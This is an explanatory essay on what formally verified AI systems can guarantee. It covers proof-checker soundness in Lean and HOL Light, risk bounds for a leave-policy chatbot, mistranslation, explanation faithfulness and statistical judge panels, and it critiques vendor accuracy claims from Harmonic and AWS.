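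Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a much simpler logic than Lean's. Candle's developers proved that it accepts only theorems that follow by HOL Light's rules, and the proof extends down to the machine code that the processor runs. Users therefore don't have to trust the kernel's source code or the compiler separately, but they still have to trust the hardware and the proof assistant that checked the proof about Candle. Candle can't check Lean proofs.

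Lean4lean is meant to become the equivalent for Lean. It can already check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, taking 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel, but Carneiro has proved only parts of it correct. The largest gap in the theory concerns inductive types, which include the nested types behind the July bug, so Lean4lean's having the same bug didn't contradict anything he had proved. Work on Lean4lean has also uncovered an earlier soundness bug in the official kernel.

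Even a finished lean4lean couldn't establish that Lean's rules never lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A proof in Lean could show that the checker follows Lean's rules, but the belief that those rules are consistent would have to rest on assumptions from outside Lean.

### How much belongs in the kernel?

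De Moura regards the July bug as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The note announcing the fix promises more testing and more independent kernels (Lean, 2026). Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, asks why the kernel had to contain so much.

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares the two designs behind this disagreement. Lean follows the de Bruijn criterion, under which a system stores the full proof so that a sceptic can write a separate program to check it. The other design comes from LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. Stored proofs had filled the memory of an earlier version, so the new system discarded each step after performing it and kept only the theorem. To prevent cheating, it made "theorem" a protected data type that only the kernel could create, and only from axioms and rules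 of inference. The drawback is that a sceptic has no stored proof to check and must trust the kernel.

Paulson returned to the subject after the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. A reader on Hacker News quotes his argument that only systems with stored proofs seem to need to put everything into the kernel. HOL Light follows Milner's design, and another reader puts its kernel at about 500 lines. The kernel has no built-in support for recursive functions. Ordinary code outside the kernel constructs them from simpler rules, and a mistake in that code leads to a failed proof instead of a false theorem.

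The 2026 record partly supports both positions. Several of the faults were in features that a kernel like HOL Light's leaves out, which supports Paulson's view. But nanoda caught some of the false proofs only because Lean had stored them, which supports de Moura's. A small kernel also has the drawback that it must justify every step of a calculation that Lean's kernel can do directly.

Lean's manual now recommends precautions against deliberate deception in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. Paulson's 2022 view that designing a proof assistant to withstand such deception "smacks of paranoia" is now less convincing.

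He also argued for proofs that people can read, since a reader may notice a wrong definition or a suspicious step that no kernel would flag. That is good advice for a proof of a few pages, but Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would take about five months to read at one line per second without a break.

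## What guarantee can a deployed system state?

The company in the leave example can promise its staff that an accepted answer is correct if five conditions hold:

1. Translation: the formal statement matches the question.
2. Specification: the formal rules include everything in the company's policy that affects the answer.
3. Premises: the employee's recorded facts are true, and the rules are still in force.
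4. Checker: the proof checker is sound.
5. Prose: the text on the employee's screen contains nothing beyond what the checker accepted.

If the checker is sound, $d = 20$ follows from the premises. If the rules are adequate and the facts are true, $d = 20$ is true of this employee. If her question was translated faithfully, $d = 20$ answers it, and if the prose adds nothing to that result, the sentence she reads is true. The proof covers only the step from the premises to $d = 20$, so the company needs other evidence for the rest.

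### Adding up the risks

The company can't be certain that all five conditions hold every time, but it can estimate how often each one fails. If $F_1$ to $F_5$ are the five failures, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) \le P(F_1 \mid \text{accepted}) + \dots + P(F_5 \mid \text{accepted})$$

With made-up numbers, the sum could look like this:

| Condition that fails | Who could notice | Failures per 1,000 accepted answers |
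|---|---|---|
| Translation | Someone who can read the formula | 20 |
| Specification | The personnel department | 10 |
| Premises | The employee or her manager | 14 |
| Checker | Anyone who runs a second checker | 1 |
| Prose | Someone who compares the text with the proof | 5 |
| Total | | 50 |

At most 50 of the 1,000 answers, or 5%, are wrong. Every wrong answer involves at least one failure, so it appears in at least one row. An answer with two failures appears twice, which can make the total too high but never too low. The bound therefore holds even if the failures are related, as when one ambiguous sentence causes both a translation error and a misleading explanation. If the failures were independent, about 4.9% of answers would have at least one, so assuming independence would lower the bound by only about 0.1 percentage points.

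The bound is less useful for long tasks. At Amazon's re:Invent conference in 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman launched Greenlight, a service that checks the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) against formal rules. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he calculates that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. The figure is closer to 37% if errors are independent. Without that assumption, adding up the risks gives 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%, which only shows that the chance of failure is at most 100%. If the errors all fell in the same few tasks, 99.9% of tasks could still succeed. Garman was arguing for formal checks, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent with a 0.1% chance of mistranslation at each step.

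### Accepted answers are not a random sample

The bound requires failure rates among accepted answers, but a company that tests its translation model will usually measure the error rate among all translations. The two can differ because some statements are easier to prove than others. Suppose, again for illustration, that the model mistranslates 5% of 1,000 questions and the system finds proofs for 60% of the faithful statements:

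| | Faithful | Mistranslated | Mistranslated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Accepted, if the system proves 80% of mistranslated ones | 570 | 40 | 6.6% |
| Accepted, if it proves 30% of mistranslated ones | 570 | 15 | 2.6% |

Translation errors that make a statement false reduce the share, because a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement from true premises. The share rises when an error makes a statement easier to prove, for example by leaving out a difficult condition or adding a convenient assumption.

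The effect is largest when the original questions are very hard. If a system can prove only 1% of faithfully translated open conjectures but 20% of mistranslated ones, then at a 5% mistranslation rate, about half of its accepted proofs concern the wrong statement. Experts therefore have good reason to read the statement first when someone announces that an AI system has solved a famous problem.

Retries can make this worse. Suppose the chatbot proposes a false answer and the premises are true. No faithful translation of that answer has a proof, so any proof the system finds must come from a wrong translation. If the system translates the answer again after each failure, and each translation has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten is wrong. A system can safely repeat the search for a proof of the same translation, but it shouldn't keep a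 new translation merely because it is provable.

A mistranslated statement can still give the right answer, as the "more than 12 months" rule does for nearly everyone. If 30 of the 40 mistranslated statements in the table gave the right answer, mistranslation would make only 10 of the 610 accepted answers, or 1.6%, wrong. The 6.6% is therefore an upper limit on the rate of wrong answers from mistranslation.

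Some mismatches are harmless because the proved statement implies the answer the user wants, which is all the translation condition requires. If the employee asks whether she gets at least 15 days, a proof that she gets exactly 20 answers her question, even though the two statements aren't equivalent.

### The prose around the proof

If a language model writes the final reply, it might turn $d = 20$ into "You are entitled to 20 days, and you can carry over any you don't use." The policy has no rule about carrying days over, so the second half of that reply is unproved, like the earlier remark that August is a quiet month.

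Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, measured how well AI systems explain certificates about compliance procedures at financial firms. A certificate might list the steps by which a case can get from an identity check to sanctions screening. A small neural network turns each certificate into English, and a second network reconstructs the certificate from the English alone. A conventional program then compares the reconstruction with the original. The explanation passes if the reconstruction contains no incorrect facts.

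On 420 test certificates, 90.0% of the explanations passed. The team also tested four general language models in all 16 pairings of writer and reader, and the best result was 76.1%, with Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles. The language models misspelled names, left items out of long lists and assigned items to the wrong part of the proof. The small network avoids misspellings by copying names from the certificate, but 20 of its 42 failures still put an item in the wrong part of the proof. In 33 of the 42, only one fact was wrong, but in a reply about leave that could be the number of days.

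The comparison gives the small network an advantage. The system could choose among results from 37 settings of the network, and for the harder kinds of certificate it chose partly by using the same reconstruction method that produced the final score. The best single setting reached 61.7%, below the best language models. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models could also generate many candidates and choose among them, but at much greater cost. When the test explanations used sentence patterns absent from training, the small network's score fell to 82.4%.

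The team calls 90.0% a lower bound because the second network misreads some correct explanations, including 3.6% of the reference explanations. But the score could also be too high, since the comparison includes only facts that a certificate can contain. If a language model added "so this customer is low-risk", the reconstructed certificate would have no place for that claim, and the explanation could still pass. The study therefore measures how accurately a system reports a proof's contents, but not how often it adds unproved claims.

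A template avoids both problems. For the leave chatbot it could be:

> You are entitled to [d] days' leave under the policy dated [date], based on [m] months' service and [h] hours a week.

A conventional program copies the values from the proof into the gaps in a template. Rodriguez and colleagues describe templates as "faithful by construction" but inflexible, because somebody has to write a new one for each kind of certificate. That is little work for a leave policy with a few standard questions. A misleading template would affect every reply that uses it, but a person needs to check each template only once.

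Templates can't explain a long mathematical argument. Harmonic's *One month in*, an early update on Aristotle, describes how the system gives its answer in both ordinary language and Lean. A user who can't read Lean depends on the ordinary-language version, so the app should mark it as an unchecked explanation.

When a chatbot has to write freely, the software can label each sentence separately. It could mark "You are entitled to 20 days" as proved from the leave policy and "You can carry over any you don't use" as not checked. Amazon's product already supplies much of the information needed for these labels. It returns separate findings for the factual claims in a reply, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, and has fields identifying the parts of a text it could not fully translate, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslation*.

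Labels can also include conditions. In one of Amazon's examples, a policy grants parental leave to employees who have a year's service and submit form HR-101. A chatbot tells someone with two years' service that she qualifies but doesn't mention the form. The result is SATISFIABLE, and a helpful label would be "true if you have submitted form HR-101".

### A statistical alternative

A system can also offer a guarantee without any formal proof, by asking a model the same question many times and having other models judge the answers. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, calculate how reliable this is. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of being right, the chance that all $N$ attempts are wrong is

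$$(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.33$, ten attempts all fail less than 2% of the time. But the system still has to pick out a correct answer, and picking at random is no better than asking once. A judge therefore assesses each answer, and a panel of $K$ judges votes on those that the first judge accepts. The system chooses at random among the answers that win a majority. The chance that its choice is wrong is

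$$\frac{(1-p)\,q^-Q^-}{p\,q^+Q^+ + (1-p)\,q^-Q^-}$$

Here $q^+$ is the chance that a single judge accepts a correct answer, and $q^-$ is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ are the same chances for the panel.

In one test, the small model Qwen3-4B had to find the seventh word of the sentence "Information about the new project was sent to all staff members." It gave the correct answer, "sent", 33% of the time. The judges assessed its answers correctly 75% of the time. By the formula, about 40% of the answers that the first judge accepts are wrong, but a panel of 17 reduces this to about 0.8%. The researchers ran the procedure 10,000 times on each of three such tasks, and the error rates matched their predictions.

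The guarantee relies on four assumptions:

- The question is fixed, and a definite rule determines which answers are correct.
- The model has some chance of getting it right.
- The attempts are independent of each other, and so are the judges' votes.
- Each judge accepts a wrong answer less than half the time.

The assumptions about the judges are the hardest to meet. If an ambiguous sentence gives each judge a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority vote of 17 independent judges will accept it about 80% of the time, so the error is more likely than with a single judge. If the judges all misread the sentence in the same way, a larger panel adds no information.

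The experiments couldn't reveal either problem because they simulated the judges with a program instead of using language models. The program took the correct verdict and reversed it at random a quarter of the time, which made the votes independent by design. Rautenberg and Schippkus conclude that assuming independence is appropriate for these simple tasks. Their results support this for the model's repeated attempts, but not for language-model judges.

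A sound proof checker doesn't rely on voting, and an outsider can use its certificate to recheck an individual answer. A statistical guarantee describes only a long series of answers, but the statistical method also works for ordinary prose.

A deployed proof system needs testing as well as proof, because testing is the only way to estimate the rates of mistranslation, outdated records and misleading prose.

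### What to publish

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people don't need to follow a long machine-checked proof, but they do need to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. He warns that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all". A plausible reason is that people who see a valid proof stop looking for mistakes. For the leave chatbot, the company could publish the following:

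| What to publish | Example | What it lets people check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | $d = 20$, where $d$ is days of paid leave per year | Translation |
| Premises with dates | Policy of 1 January; payroll record read on 3 March | Specification and premises |
| Checker versions | The exact release of each checker | Known bugs |
| Certificate | A file that another program can recheck | The proof |
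| Coverage | 210 of 1,000 questions answered | How often the system abstains |
| Measured error among accepted answers | 0 wrong in a random sample of 300 | All five conditions together |

The first four items belong with each answer, and the last two describe the system over a period. An employee who sees "32 hours a week, according to payroll" next to her answer can correct the record if it is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that some certificates may have to stay private because they can reveal how a business works. The company could still show those to an auditor.

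To measure the error rate, the company should take a random sample of accepted answers and have people work out the correct answers from the original questions, the policy and reliable records. The reviewers shouldn't start from the formulas, or they may repeat the translator's mistakes. If 1% of accepted answers were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than 1% are wrong. To claim that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, the company would need a sample of about 3,000 with no errors. It should repeat the test when the policy, the models or the kinds of question change.

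Amazon's system can supply several of these items. According to AWS, a customer saves a fixed version of each policy before using it, and the system produces a "fidelity report" that scores how well the rules represent the source document. The report's coverage score applies only to the document, so the customer still has to measure what share of users' questions the system can answer. Bayless and colleagues write that findings such as VALID and INVALID contain enough information for an independent third party to rederive them with a theorem prover.

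### "Hallucination-free"

Harmonic could defend this phrase by comparing Aristotle to a calculator. Nobody says that a calculator hallucinates when someone types in the wrong number. Apart from bugs in the checker, the phrase is fair if a user writes the problem and reads the result in Lean. The user is then responsible for the statement, and Lean's kernel checks every step of the reasoning.

The comparison no longer works when the user writes in English. The model then writes the formal statement, so a mistranslation is the model's error, and the user may receive a false answer with a valid proof. Prose explanations create the same risk. In The Decoder's report on Aristotle, Harmonic claims that formal verification removes the need for human review. That is reasonable for the steps of a proof, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the question.

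In its press release, Harmonic describes a technology that "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations". The release does not limit this claim to supported domains, as chief executive Tudor Achim does. Çelebi (2025) reports in *Harmonic's new AI aims to solve math without errors* that the company also planned to expand into physics and statistics. In physics, a proof guarantees a correct answer about nature only if its premises are true of nature. A safer claim would be "Lean has checked every formal proof we release".

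### "Provably correct"

In program verification, "correct" has long meant "meets its specification", so the term is accurate if the maker names the specification. AWS comes close when its documentation describes content as "provably consistent with your policy". Here, "policy" means the formal version, so the customer still has to know how well that version matches the original document and how well the system translates each reply.

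Other statements from the company omit the specification. When Garman announced the checks in 2024, he said they could confirm that "the factual statements made by models are accurate". In ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, Peter van der Putten, head of the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, replied that the tool was useful in narrow domains with known rules but wasn't a "generic silver bullet".

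Garman went further with Greenlight, saying that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about breaking rules is defensible if the formal model of the agent is accurate and the software enforces the rules. But ruling out misinterpretation is not defensible, because Greenlight translates rules from ordinary language, which can introduce errors. It also infers some rules from agents' past behavior, and there may be no written policy to check those formulas against.

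His colleague Bice was more careful. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report on the launch, he explains that a proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. He adds that AI safety has no miracle solution and calls Greenlight one tool among several.

### "99% accurate"

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the claim of "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" and, in the same sentence, offers "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". But the 99% figure can only come from testing, because a proof that a conclusion follows from its premises has no accuracy rate.

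The number is defensible if it refers to the measure that Bayless and colleagues call soundness. Engineers of safety-critical systems often express reliability in "nines", with 99% as two nines and 99.9% as three. For a company with a busy chatbot, it is useful to know that fewer than 1% of requests end in a wrong approval.

A customer would naturally misread "99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" as meaning that the system recognises 99 of every 100 correct answers. "Up to" also sets no lower limit on the accuracy. AWS could instead state the figures from its own test: "On unreviewed policies, fewer than 1% of requests ended in a wrong approval, 94% of approvals were right, and the system approved 15% of the correct answers."
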